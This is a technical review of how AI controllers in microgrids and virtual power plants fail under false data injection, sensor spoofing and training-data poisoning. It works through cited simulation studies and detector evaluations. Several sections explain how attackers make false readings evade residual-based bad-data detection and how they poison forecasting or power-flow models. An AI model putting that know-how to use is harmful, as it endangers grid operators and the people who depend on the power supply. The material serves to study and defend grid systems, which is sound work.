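# Failure modes of AI controllers in microgrids and virtual power plants: corrupted inputs, algorithmic manipulation and flawed automated decisions

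## How microgrids and virtual power plants are controlled, and where AI is used

A microgrid is a local group of electricity users and small power sources that can run connected to the main grid or, when the main grid fails, as an island. A virtual power plant (VPP) is a collection of many scattered batteries, thermostats, car chargers and solar panels that software coordinates to act as one power plant. The devices in both are called distributed energy resources (DERs), meaning small generators, batteries or controllable loads on the local grid, often owned by customers. Conventional software has controlled such devices for decades, but some newer software learns from data. An AI controller is a learned model or AI agent whose output sets, or directly shapes, the commands that DERs receive.

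### Power balance and the three control layers

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so the power going in has to match the power coming out at every moment. Frequency shows how well they match. It is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, 50 or 60 depending on the country, and the large spinning generators set it together. They slow down when consumption exceeds generation, which lowers the frequency, and speed up when there is too much generation. Voltage, the electrical pressure that pushes current through a device, varies more from place to place. It drops along a street where demand is heavy and rises where rooftop panels send power back up the line. Equipment tolerates only a limited range of frequency and voltage, and protective devices disconnect it when either goes too far outside that range.

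A microgrid has less room for error than a national grid. Many of its sources connect through inverters, the electronic devices that link a solar panel or battery to the alternating-current grid and follow programmed settings. An inverter has no heavy rotor whose momentum could carry the system through a sudden shortfall. She, Li and colleagues (2022) list this low inertia, along with small size and greater uncertainty, among the features that make microgrids hard to control in their review, *Fusion of Microgrid Control with Model-free Reinforcement Learning*. They divide microgrid control into three layers that differ mainly in speed.

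Primary control is the fastest layer, and it runs inside each device without any network. It usually uses droop, a rule that copies the way a spinning generator slows under load. *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, by Shereen, Kazari and Dán, gives the rule as ω = ωₙ − *mP*, where ω is the inverter's frequency, *P* is the active power it delivers, ωₙ is a reference value and *m* is the droop coefficient. Everything on one island settles at the same frequency, so two inverters with the same reference must end up with the same *mP*. The one with half the coefficient therefore carries twice the load, without any communication between them. A matching rule lowers voltage as an inverter supplies more reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing net work. The same paper puts primary control on a timescale of seconds. *A-CPES* (2026), a reference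 framework for AI agents in energy systems, places protection and primary frequency control in a band from milliseconds to seconds, and an inverter's inner loops do act in small fractions of a second.

Droop control stops a fall in frequency but leaves the frequency slightly off target. Secondary control removes the remaining error over seconds to minutes by adjusting the references, ωₙ and its voltage counterpart. A central controller can do this for the whole microgrid, but it is then a single point of failure. Alternatively, each generator can calculate the adjustment from measurements that it exchanges with its neighbours.

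Tertiary control chooses which sources run, when batteries charge and how much power to buy over minutes to hours. It typically does this by solving an optimal power flow problem, which finds the cheapest set of outputs that obeys the physics of the network and stays within its limits. The results become the set points for the layers below. According to She and colleagues, the primary layer mostly determines whether a microgrid is stable, so an AI controller's effect on stability depends largely on which layer it is in.

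### An island and a fleet

While a microgrid is connected, its inverters can follow the main grid's voltage and frequency, and any surplus or shortage flows across the connection point. Once it islands, a local device must set the voltage and frequency for the others to follow, and the main grid can no longer compensate for mistakes. Duke Energy's microgrid in Hot Springs, North Carolina, had to do this in 2024, when flooding from Hurricane Helene badly damaged the local substation. With 2 MW of solar panels and a 4.4 MWh battery, it powered the town centre for 143 hours in an emergency that could have left the town without power for more than 262 hours. *Virtual Power Plant Architecture and Resilient Design* (Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2026), an Idaho National Laboratory report, gives these figures and does not mention AI in its account of the episode.

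A VPP normally leaves that work to the main grid. The aggregator, the business that enrols DERs and usually operates the VPP, need not own any power lines. Culler and colleagues describe four levels: the customers who host the devices, the VPP provider with its software platform, the utility that runs the local network, and the operator of the bulk power system. The platform sends commands over Wi-Fi or cellular links, often through a manufacturer's programming interface, so a request to a thermostat may first pass through its maker's cloud. The platform may be able to reach an electric car through the vehicle itself, the charger or the household's electrical panel.

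Utilities and grid operators pay VPPs for energy, capacity, ancillary services and resilience. For energy, the platform shifts consumption or battery charging to cheap hours. Rocky Mountain Power's WattSmart programme, for example, charges home batteries at under 3 cents per kilowatt-hour and discharges them when power can cost ten times as much. Capacity is a promise to be available at the peak, ancillary services support frequency and voltage, and resilience is backup power in an outage. Much of the revenue comes from emergencies, so aggregators have to deliver when the grid has the least spare power. In PJM, the grid region that covers parts of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic, payments for demand response, in which customers cut their use on request, rose 240% to $523.6 million in 2025, and emergency response made up 88% of that (Howland, 2026, *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to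 more than 1 GW*).

Some VPPs respond quickly. Culler and colleagues report that customers' WattSmart batteries can help rebalance frequency within three seconds, and that they provided this kind of secondary control 153 times between October 2023 and November 2024.

On 29 July 2025, a virtual power plant of more than 100,000 home batteries in California delivered an average of 535 MW between 7 and 9 p.m., according to a Brattle analysis reported in pv magazine USA's *100000 residential batteries in california tested as one distributed power plant* (2025). Sunrun aggregated two-thirds of the batteries and Tesla the rest. Inside Climate News' *Virtual Power Plants Showed Up for Their Biggest Test Yet* reports that the effect was clearly visible in the state grid operator's demand curve. This was a real dispatch of a deployed system, but neither account credits it to AI.

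North America had 1,940 VPP deployments in 2025 with a combined capacity of 37.5 GW, or about 19 MW each on average, according to figures that Culler and colleagues cite from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The number of deployments grew by 33% in a year, from 1,459, while capacity grew by only 13.7%, from 33 GW, according to PV Tech's *North American VPP capacity grows 13.7% as market ‘broadened more than deepened’* (2025). The American Public Power Association reports that residential customers account for only 10.2% of the VPP capacity in wholesale markets.

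Wood Mackenzie's estimate was still its latest in October 2026. That month, Heatmap's *Google Bets Big on Virtual Power Plants With 1 Gigawatt Voltus Deal* (2026) described a plan by Google and the aggregator Voltus to add another gigawatt over three or four years. In June 2026, Tesla, Sunrun and Renew Home had announced a larger agreement to deliver more than 16 GW, as Bonner (2026) reported in *Tesla, Sunrun, Renew Home announce 16GW VPP framework, focus on PJM*. Both figures are planned rather than installed capacity. The US Department of Energy has estimated that the United States could reach 80 to 160 GW by 2030, while five more years of growth at 13.7% would bring all of North America to about 71 GW. None of these figures measures how much capacity AI controllers dispatch, and no good public figure for that seems to exist.

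### Four kinds of AI controller

In the most established kind of AI controller, a learned model predicts load, solar output or prices, and a conventional optimiser turns the prediction into a schedule within limits written by an engineer. Grid operators already use AI to predict swings in supply and demand, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), another Idaho National Laboratory paper. VPP platforms also routinely forecast and optimise, but Culler and colleagues do not identify the models inside them. It is therefore certain that learned forecasts are used commercially on power grids, and a reasonable guess that any particular VPP uses them. Stewart and colleagues explain that large utilities can build and test their own models, whereas small ones tend to buy a finished product with the model already inside. Those buyers may also have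 to guess whether their product uses learned forecasts.

With a forecaster, the optimiser still enforces whatever limits it was given. A bad forecast produces a feasible plan for the wrong day.

Replacing the optimiser with a neural network removes that division of labour. The usual reason is speed, because a trained network produces an answer in one pass while a solver has to iterate. *A Three-Stage Unsupervised Online Physics-Informed Neural Network for Microgrid Optimal Power Flow* (2026) describes such a network for an islanded microgrid, tested in simulation on a laptop against a standard solver with the same objective and constraints. According to the paper, earlier networks of this type needed training before deployment and produced costlier schedules than conventional optimisation. Few real microgrids resemble the test system, which carries up to 85 MW of load and has about 86% of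 its installed capacity in coal, gas and nuclear units.

In research, neural networks have also taken over faster control. In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026), a numerical method computes good responses to many sampled disturbances in a simplified model of a diesel-and-wind microgrid. A network then learns to imitate those responses, with a mathematical condition for stability built into its training, and is tested in a detailed simulation. In *On Physics-Informed Neural Network Control for Power Electronics* (2024), a network also trained by imitation controlled a real DC/DC converter in a laboratory. The converter steps a direct-current voltage down to a lower one.

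Reinforcement learning does not need examples of good control. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually settles on a policy, a rule that maps each observed situation to an action. She et al. identify three ways to use it in a microgrid: tuning the parameters of an existing controller, adding a correction to its output, or replacing it. The policy depends heavily on the reward. In *AutoGrid AI* (2025), a simulation with data from the Rye microgrid, the reward favoured islanded operation, and the learned policy met all demand while keeping the microgrid islanded 71% of the time. It also cost more to run than either a simple rule-based program or an optimiser with foresight, because it bought power from the grid when it could have used the battery.

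Some learned policies have been tested in real homes. *Real-World Implementation of Reinforcement Learning Based Energy Coordination* covers a four-week pilot in which eight homes jointly tracked a target power signal. The learned policy only ranked the households from which to draw flexibility, while a conventional feedback controller handled real-time dispatch. In *HomeLabGym* (2024), a policy trained in simulation controlled a real test home for four days and earned a reward 2% below the simulated figure. The loss was small, but four days in one building is limited evidence. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, write that the remaining obstacles to wider use are the amount of data required, the difficulty of interpreting the policies, and the need to demonstrate safe behaviour in conditions outside the training set.

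The newest kind is the language-model agent, which takes a request in ordinary words and calls grid software to carry it out. In *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026), a language model alone gave a wrong value from memory when asked about losses on a network with DERs, while the agent ran a power-flow solver and got the right one. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, propose a design rule in which the model interprets and plans, a trusted solver does the arithmetic, and a separate check determines whether the result is released. On benchmark data for electric-car charging, their agent matched the solver's optimum, while the language model alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much charging demand unmet as the agent did.

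Jonah and colleagues gave the model more freedom. Their agent retrieved half-hourly electricity prices, weather and solar forecasts, then chose start times for a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger. Over a seven-day software test, agents built on five different language models achieved 96.7–98.0% of the savings that a perfect schedule would make over a simple off-peak timer. In some runs, however, the agent explained a deadline correctly and then set a schedule that missed it. The models were small or already ageing by the end of 2026, so the error rates will become outdated sooner than the type of error.

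Agents that dispatch DERs remain a research topic, although related products are on sale. Dairyland Power Cooperative offers other rural cooperatives a generative AI platform called VoltWrite. Stewart and colleagues give the example of using it to help inspectors in the field, a task far removed from controlling batteries. *A-CPES* proposes keeping agents out of the fastest control loops, because those loops need predictable, testable behaviour and an agent's running time varies. It considers agents useful on timescales of minutes to days.

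The experiments look different when sorted by speed:

| Control layer | Typical timescale | AI controller tested | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Fractions of a second to seconds | Neural network controlling a power converter | Laboratory hardware |
| Secondary | Seconds to minutes | Reinforcement learning for voltage in a four-generator island (Shereen and colleagues) | Simulation |
| Tertiary | Minutes to hours | Reinforcement learning in a test home; language-model agents scheduling appliances | Real building; software only |

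*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) gives a range of control frequencies for microgrid scheduling equivalent to one decision every 15 to 55 minutes. That is long enough to check a decision or for a person to object to it, provided that the system has a procedure for doing so.

### One command, from measurement to response

On a hot afternoon, a utility asks a VPP for help at seven. Sensors in one of the VPP's home batteries measure its charge and power flow, and its inverter reports them to the controller over the household's internet connection. Measurements that devices send to a controller over a network are called telemetry. The first possible failure is a false measurement of present conditions, which occurs when someone deceives or impersonates the sensor (sensor spoofing) or alters its report on the way to the controller (false data injection).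 Grid operators run statistical tests for readings that are inconsistent with each other, a defence known as bad-data detection.

The platform uses the telemetry and weather data to forecast how much electricity the household will use and how much its battery can spare. The forecasting model was trained on old records, possibly months earlier. Data poisoning corrupts those records, so the model is flawed after training or retraining even if all the current readings are accurate.

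An optimiser, a neural network, a learned policy or an agent then chooses a power level and duration, such as 3 kW for two hours. A manipulated model is one that an attacker misleads while it is in use, through an adversarial input (a small change chosen to cause a large error) or, for a language-model agent, a prompt injection (text in its data that it treats as an instruction). An unforced error is a bad decision made without an attacker's involvement, perhaps because of distribution shift, meaning that current conditions differ from those in the training data. *PowerDAG* (2026) gives an example from grid analysis in which an agent skips the step that updates the network model but still runs the power-flow solver. The solver returns a success message for the outdated model, and the agent continues with its task.

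In the next stage, dispatch, the platform divides its target among thousands of devices and sends each one its share, often through a manufacturer's cloud. An intruder who controls this stage can command the devices directly, without having to fool the AI.

The inverter then applies its own programmed limits and changes its output by roughly the amount requested. In *HomeLabGym*, the real battery often charged at less than the requested 1 kW. The next round of telemetry shows the shortfall, so the controller can correct for it. A controller that assumes the battery charged at the requested rate will overestimate the stored energy when it plans the next interval.

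## False measurements: sensor spoofing and false data injection

An AI controller can work as designed and still send a harmful command, because it acts on whatever measurements reach it. Sensor spoofing makes a reading false at its source, as when someone holds an ice pack against a thermostat so that it reports a cold room. False data injection alters the reading later, for instance in a home gateway or a manufacturer's cloud. Encryption and authentication make it much harder to alter a reading on its way, but they don't stop spoofing, which needs other defences because the reading is already false when the sensor sends it.

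Wrong numbers also reach controllers in other ways. Noise is the small random error in every measurement, and it tends to average out. A faulty sensor can be badly wrong for months, but nobody has chosen its error to agree with the other readings. Replayed data are genuine readings that someone has recorded and sent again later, so only their timing is false. A false clock signal corrupts the timestamps but not the values, so the controller compares readings from different moments. A forged command goes to the device rather than the controller, and can discharge a battery without falsifying any measurement.

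Research papers do not always distinguish false measurements from forged commands. *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, Hassanaly and colleagues, 2024) applies the term "false data injection" to an attacker who changes the droop coefficients of inverters in a simulated transmission grid. The measurements in that simulation stay accurate, so the attack counts as a forged command under the definitions used here.

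A denial-of-service attack, which stops data from arriving, can have the same effect on a controller as false data if the controller keeps using outdated values. Beikbabaei, Larsen and Mehrizi-Sani (2024), in *Model-Free Cyber-Resilient Coordinated Inverter Control in a Microgrid*, simulated a microgrid with eight inverters, six of which exchanged signals every millisecond through a real network switch. In one test, the attacker cut the link just after a planned change in output. The inverters kept using the last values they had received, and the voltage at one of them fell to 0.940 of its nominal value instead of 0.973.

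### State estimation and the residual test

Grid operators check measurements against each other through state estimation, which calculates the most likely voltages and flows from incomplete, noisy readings. The simplest version assumes that

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *z* is the list of *m* measurements and *x* is the list of *n* unknown quantities that describe the grid's state. The matrix *H* comes from the network's layout and the properties of its lines, and converts any given state into the readings that perfect meters would show. The last term, *e*, is measurement error.

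The measurements normally outnumber the unknowns, so no state fits every measurement exactly. The estimator chooses the state that minimizes the weighted sum of squared mismatches, *x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*, where *W* gives accurate meters more weight. The remaining mismatch, *z* − *Hx̂*, is the residual. Bad-data detection raises an alarm when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold τ. If the meter errors follow a normal distribution, the weighted squared residual follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, which lets the operator set τ for a chosen rate of false alarms.

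In a simple example, one cable brings 100 kW into a junction and two others carry away 60 kW and 40 kW. Each cable has a meter, but only two of the flows are independent, because the inflow must equal the sum of the outflows. If an attacker raises only the inflow reading, to 120 kW, and the meters are equally accurate, the best fit is 113.3 kW in and 66.7 and 46.7 kW out. Each reading then differs from its estimate by 6.7 kW. If the meters have a standard error of 1 kW, the squared residuals add up to 133, which exceeds the threshold of 6.6 for a 1% false-alarm rate and sets off the alarm.

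If the attacker instead raises the inflow and the first outflow by 20 kW each, the readings become 120, 80 and 40 kW. These balance, so the residual is zero, as it was for the true readings, but the estimate now includes 20 kW of demand that does not exist.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result. Let the attacker add a list of errors *a* to the measurements, with *a* = *Hc* for some list *c*. The estimator's formula turns *Hc* back into *c*, so the estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*. The new residual is

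(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the old residual. Readings that would have passed the test still pass, however large *c* is. At the junction, *x* consists of the two outflows and *c* is (20, 0), which gives *a* = (20, 20, 0).

Liu and colleagues also proved that an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always find an error that goes undetected. At the junction, *m* − *n* is 1, so any two meters are enough. On a large network, an attacker may need far fewer than *m* − *n* meters. In simulations of a standard 300-node test grid with 1,122 meters, falsifying one chosen state variable took 10 meters in most cases. These simulations did not involve AI, but a learned controller that takes its inputs from such an estimator receives the same error.

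### Why local grids are more exposed

*m* − *n* is the number of spare readings the operator has. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, used simulated grids with 72 measurements for 27 unknowns and 700 for 235. They describe these ratios, 2.7 and 3.0, as within the range reported for utilities' estimators. In a linear model with 72 measurements and 27 unknowns, an attacker would need 46 meters to be certain of success. In a neighbourhood network with the same 27 unknowns but only 30 measurements, an attacker would need just four. Microgrids also have limited sensor redundancy, according to Rao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven detection of false data injection attacks in OLTC-controlled microgrids*.

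Some of those 30 may be estimates based on past consumption, because operators of local networks often have no live meter on a given load. Such an estimate is rough, so it receives little weight in *W*, which makes a false reading easier to hide. Suppose the junction's 40 kW outflow is an estimate with a standard error of 10 kW, and the attacker again raises only the inflow reading to 120 kW. The estimator now assigns almost all the extra power to the unmetered load, putting it at 59.6 kW. The weighted squared residual falls from 133 to 3.9, below the threshold of 6.6, so the false reading passes without any matching change elsewhere.

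DER telemetry is often even harder to check. No utility meter shows how much energy a home battery holds. A meter at the house records only the combined effect of the battery, the solar panels and the appliances, so the mismatch created by a false report of the battery's output can look like ordinary appliance use, such as an oven running. Aggregators also reach their devices over public networks, whose firewalls and detection are weaker than those of a utility's private network, as Wu, Gong and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Novel FDIA Model for Virtual Power Plant Cyber–Physical Systems*.

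### Experiments on microgrids, batteries and VPPs

Shereen and colleagues tested false readings against secondary voltage control in their simulated four-generator island. They compared two conventional controllers with two trained by reinforcement learning, and also used reinforcement learning to train the attacker. The attacker could shift each voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal value and each frequency reading by up to 1%. When the attacker had trained against the controller it faced, the average peak voltage deviation was 16.6% with the standard conventional controller, 13.3% with a version that discards extreme readings from neighbours, and 4.8% and 6.8% with the two learned controllers.

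That is evidence for learned control, but weaker evidence than it appears. Attacks trained against the standard conventional controller did more damage to the learned controllers, with deviations of 6.6% and 8.9%, than attacks designed for them. The attacks designed for the learned controllers were therefore not the worst possible, and a better search might find some that do even more damage. Shereen and colleagues suggest that the learned controllers behave more randomly, which makes it harder to learn to attack them. They also found that false readings from two generators did almost as much harm as false readings from all four. The simulation had no attack detector.

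Battery charge is an attractive target because no sensor measures it directly, so software has to estimate it from voltage and current. In *Invisible Manipulation*, Xiao, Song and colleagues (2024) built a real-time simulation of an islanded microgrid with a 3 MW/12 MWh battery and ran the control centre on a separate computer. Only the attacker used AI. Its policy, trained by reinforcement learning on 18 days of operating data, falsified the battery's reported voltage, current and charge but no other grid measurements.

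The control centre compared each reading with a permitted range, applied the residual test, and recalculated the charge from the reported voltage and current. The recalculation added little, since the attacker controlled the link that carried the charge, voltage and current readings. In one run, the error had grown to 17.9 percentage points by 8 a.m. The true charge was then 3.2%, but the control centre's figure was about 21%, just above the 20% minimum it was supposed to maintain. In a run where the attacker aimed for a particular error, the gap reached 26.2 points.

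This attack stayed within the tolerance that the test allows for ordinary noise, rather than following the *a* = *Hc* recipe, which would have required changes to other meters. The median residual rose from 0.062 without an attack to between 0.072 and 0.081 with one, but never crossed the alarm threshold. An operator who tracked that median over several hours might have noticed the shift, although Xiao and colleagues did not test this.

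Wu and colleagues studied dispatch in a simulated 62-node network that includes a VPP. Their attacker simultaneously falsifies the reported switch positions, generator outputs and line flows. The false data must pass the residual test and a check that the reported network is connected and has no loops. A conventional optimiser, with no learned model, then calculates a dispatch plan for the falsified network instead of the real one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the combined attack does more harm with fewer resources than ordinary false data injection, and that the system is most vulnerable when it has little renewable generation. In their simulation, one operator dispatches both the grid and the VPP's devices, which they acknowledge does not happen in practice.

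The attackers in these studies need a good deal of information and access:

| Study | What the attacker had to know | What the attacker had to control |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Network layout and line properties | Enough meters, or their data on the way to the control centre |
| Shereen and colleagues | Network layout, electrical properties and control settings, but not necessarily the type of secondary controller | Voltage and frequency readings from some or all of the generators |
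| Xiao and colleagues | Network model, alarm limits, method of estimating charge, past data and live grid measurements | The battery's reported voltage, current and charge |
| Wu and colleagues | The target grid and how its operator runs it | Any meter, plus reports of switch positions and generator output |

Wu and colleagues defend their assumptions as consistent with other research on false data injection. They are right, but this also means that much of this research measures what a very well-informed attacker could do and provides little evidence of how likely such an attacker is.

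### How undetectable these attacks are

The proof by Liu and colleagues covers one test applied to one snapshot of readings in a linear model of the grid, and each of these assumptions can be false.

The attacker must know *H*, but Liu and colleagues note that a grid's configuration changes often, through maintenance and equipment failures, and that normally only the control centre has the current configuration. Real grids are also nonlinear. Hoque and colleagues explain that an attack designed on the linear model will generally show up in an estimator that uses the full equations, although an attacker with the exact nonlinear model can still leave the residual unchanged.

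Secrecy is a weak defence, however. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) cites seven papers on attacks that need only an incomplete network model or none at all, including some that learn the relationships from measurements. This is plausible because anyone who watched the junction's three readings for a day would notice that the first is always the sum of the other two. A small local grid has fewer such relationships to learn than a national one.

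The attacker also has to reach the right channels. If the operator protects *n* meters whose readings together determine the state, an error of the form *Hc* can leave those readings unchanged only if *c* = 0, so no undetectable attack remains. At the junction, protecting any two of the three meters is enough. An independent meter whose data arrive by a separate route is useful for the same reason, and this defence belongs with the runtime checks discussed later. In the battery experiment, a second current sensor with its own link would probably have exposed the false readings.

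Another check compares measurements with the patterns a grid's state follows over time, which a single snapshot does not show. Hoque and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on a simulated 118-node grid. The first forecasts the next state and adds up the forecast errors. An attacker can defeat it by introducing false data so slowly that the forecast adapts. The second learns which combinations of voltages and angles occur in normal operation and measures how far the current state lies from them, so the speed of the change does not matter. It caught every attack that moved an angle by 0.05° or more per step. At 0.02° per step, it caught 48% of attacks, against 14% for the forecasting method. Attackers can still evade it by coordinating changes at many points to keep the state within its normal patterns, but this requires more knowledge and access.

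Human judgement is the last obstacle that Liu and colleagues list, since an experienced operator may notice something odd. A VPP that dispatches thousands of batteries automatically largely lacks this safeguard.

### The record of learned detectors

Researchers have also trained models to recognise attacks. The first attempts used standard classifiers such as support vector machines, according to *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025), which also notes that labelled examples of attacks are hard to obtain. Most researchers therefore simulate their own attacks, and the resulting scores can be very high.

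*Cyberattack Detection in Virtualized Microgrids Using LightGBM and Knowledge-Distilled Classifiers* (Ogiesoba-Eguakun and Rath, 2026) reports 99.72% accuracy in identifying whether a simulated ten-generator microgrid was operating normally or under one of six types of attack. A second model, which only had to separate attacks from normal operation, scored 94.8%. The lower score on the simpler task is odd, because a model that identifies the right condition 99.72% of the time also separates attacks from normal operation at least that often.

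Both figures are hard to interpret because of the data behind them. Each of the seven conditions came from a single one-second run sampled every two microseconds, and the researchers split the samples randomly between training and testing. Almost every test sample therefore had a near-copy in the training set, so a classifier could score well by recognising which run a sample came from. The test also included no new types of attack.

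Rao and colleagues trained several classifiers on 6,000 synthetic samples of readings from a tap changer, a device that adjusts a transformer's voltage. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 99.83% accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier reached 58.17% on the same data and raised false alarms on 49.33% of normal samples. If the system checked once a minute, even the random forest's false-alarm rate of 0.13% would produce almost two false alarms a day.

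Hoque and colleagues measured how much an attack detector's score depends on the way it is tested. They trained a random forest on recorded network traffic and electrical measurements, and scored it with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. The random forest scored 0.96 on randomly shuffled data. It averaged 0.88 when trained on earlier data and tested on later data, and scored 0.80 in a single test on the last quarter of each recording. A neural network that processed several time windows together had the highest score on shuffled data, 0.99, but also the largest drop, to 0.87. Even the lower scores may be too high, because each type of attack was recorded in a separate session.

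A detector's inputs can matter more than its model. Hoque and colleagues also tested a detector on real traffic in IEC-104, a protocol control centres use to communicate with substations. It caught 87–98% of the attacks that changed the pattern of messages, but only 11–35% of those that changed the values inside them. The detector read message headers, which do not contain the values, so a better model with the same inputs would not have helped.

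Detectors vary widely in how well they catch unfamiliar attacks. In the software comparison in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026), one random forest missed almost none of the false data from some attack generators but more than 90% from others. Average performance across such different attacks is a poor guide to performance on the next one, particularly if the attacker has designed it around the detector. Detectors are also trained models, so small crafted changes to their inputs can fool them in the same way as they fool an AI controller.

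Beikbabaei and colleagues trained a separate neural network for each of the six communicating inverters, using simulated faults, load changes and attacks in which a signal jumped or rose steadily. In tests on the simulated microgrid with real network hardware, the detectors caught these types of attack within 6 to 16 milliseconds. They raised no false alarms during a short circuit, a change in load and a change in set points. An attack with randomly switching values, which the training data did not include, took 120 milliseconds to detect. This was too late to prevent most of the voltage rise, which peaked at 1.09 times the nominal value, compared with 1.12 without any defence.

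Part of the delay may come from the alarm rule, which requires six positive results in a row to prevent false alarms. False alarms would do harm because an alarm makes the inverter replace its neighbours' signals with a second network's predictions. The replacement is imperfect even when the alarm is correct. In one test, the voltage fell to 0.961 of nominal with the replacement and 0.922 without it, but the frequency varied more, from 59.82 to 60.12 Hz with the replacement and from 59.93 to 60.08 Hz without it.

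## Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is the corruption of data that an operator uses to train or retrain a model. An attacker can falsify live readings that later enter the training archive, or edit the archive directly. A false reading that passes every check can harm both current operation and later forecasts, because the controller acts on it at once and the platform stores it in the archive that will train the next forecasting model. In *Data Poisoning*, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on power grids and found much less work on poisoning than on attacks against models in use. They attribute the gap to an assumption that training is secure.

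Poisoned training data takes effect only after the next training run, but the damage can then last long after the attacker loses access. False data injection stops working once access is lost, because the next accurate reading corrects the controller's estimate of the grid's state. Poisoning can also cause errors only in rare conditions, since a model can learn one pattern for mild weather and another for heatwaves.

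Suppose a model forecasts daily load with an average error of 3%, and an attacker lowers the recorded load by 20% on the hottest 5% of days in its training data. After retraining, the model is as accurate as before on ordinary days, but its forecasts are about 20% too low on very hot ones. Its average error over the year rises by only 0.85 percentage points, to 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.85%. On a very hot day with a true load of 100 MW, however, it forecasts 80 MW. The 20 MW shortfall is about the capacity of an average North American VPP, and the aggregator may already have sold the stored energy that could have covered it.

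### General damage, chosen errors and accidents

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes three aims of poisoning attacks. An indiscriminate attack makes a model worse overall, while a targeted attack causes particular errors, as in the hot-day example. A backdoor leaves the model accurate until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input.

In *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, Sánchez Collado (2026) used software tests to compare general and targeted poisoning of a neural network that sorts electrical waveforms into 17 classes, one normal and 16 for disturbances. Trained on clean data, the network was 98.15% accurate and classified 26 disturbances as normal. Adding noise to 160 of the 640 features in the training data, chosen at random, cut accuracy to 69.45%, a drop any operator would notice. Sánchez Collado then added noise to just 43 features,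 chosen with explanation tools that estimate how much each input matters to a model. Accuracy fell only to 97.05%, but the network classified an average of 276 disturbances as normal.

That average is unreliable because its standard deviation was 372. A narrower attack on 15 features gave steadier results, with 96 ± 38 missed disturbances and an accuracy of 97.70%. But one network intrusion detector in the same work still classified no attacks as normal traffic after targeted poisoning. These models monitor a grid and do not control it.

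Contamination can also be accidental, for example when a sensor sticks, someone enters the wrong units or a clock drifts. Sánchez Collado simulated a deliberate version of the clock problem by shifting the timestamps in 68,303 of 84,000 records. The accuracy of an intrusion detector trained on the altered data fell from 99.52% to 93.30% in the worst of three variants. An accidental clock fault that shifted the same records would presumably do the same damage.

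### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Researchers usually write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another, which *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) describes as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses poisoned records *P* to

maximise *J*(θ̂(*P*)), where θ̂(*P*) = argmin over θ of *L*(θ; *C* ∪ *P*)

Here *C* is the clean data, *L* is the error that training minimises, θ̂(*P*) is the model parameters the operator gets by training on both *C* and *P*, and *J* measures the harm. The operator solves the inner problem by training the model as usual, and the attacker has to anticipate the result.

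In general machine-learning research, *J* is often the model's error on new data. On a grid, it can be the extra cost of the schedule or the amount by which the schedule breaks the network's limits. The choice matters because a small forecast error at the evening peak can cost far more than a large one at 3 a.m.

The attacker also faces limits on *P*. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker can only alter the outcomes in real records, within a fixed total budget. The damage carried over to test data not used to design the attack. Finding the best *P* exactly would require retraining the model for every candidate, so attacks on neural networks rely on approximations. The harm found in an experiment is therefore a lower bound on what the best attack could do under the same limits.

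### Poisoned replacements for a power-flow solver

Poisoning matters more when a neural network replaces the optimiser, because no solver then checks its output against the grid's limits. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) tested three such networks in simulation. Each network was trained on 200 examples from a 200-node test grid, using DC optimal power flow, a linear approximation that leaves out voltage levels.

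The penalty design increases the training error whenever a schedule breaks a limit. This trains the network to avoid violations but does not prevent them in use. The repair design, DC3, predicts part of the schedule, calculates the rest from the grid's equations, and then takes a fixed number of correction steps towards a schedule within the limits. In the direct-mapping design, LOOP-LC, the network outputs a point in a box-shaped region, and a formula converts every point in that region into a schedule within the limits.

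The simulated attacker knew the training data and shifted the recorded demand values by up to 75%, in whichever direction increased the model's error most, but left the recorded generation schedules unchanged. For example, if a demand of 100 MW is recorded as 25 MW alongside a schedule for 100 MW, the model can learn to schedule about four times as much generation as customers need.

| Design | Cost gap, clean data | Cost gap, poisoned data | Limit violation, clean data | Limit violation, poisoned data |
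|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 11.4% | 220% | 0.06 | 30.0 |
| Repair (DC3) | 1.7% | 277% | 0.10 | 33.3 |
| Direct mapping (LOOP-LC) | 3.8% | 11.0% | 0 | 0 |

The cost gap is the average difference from the true optimum, as a share of that optimum. The limit violation is the average distance to the nearest schedule that obeys every constraint. Agah and colleagues give no unit for this distance, so the limit violation is useful only for comparing the designs.

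The repair design went from the cheapest with clean data to the most expensive with poisoned data. More correction steps might have reduced its violations, but they would have taken more computing time and possibly raised the cost. Direct mapping's extra cost almost tripled, but it never broke a limit. It took 0.07 seconds per run, about 400 times as long as the penalty design, which hardly matters for a schedule that operators update every 15 minutes.

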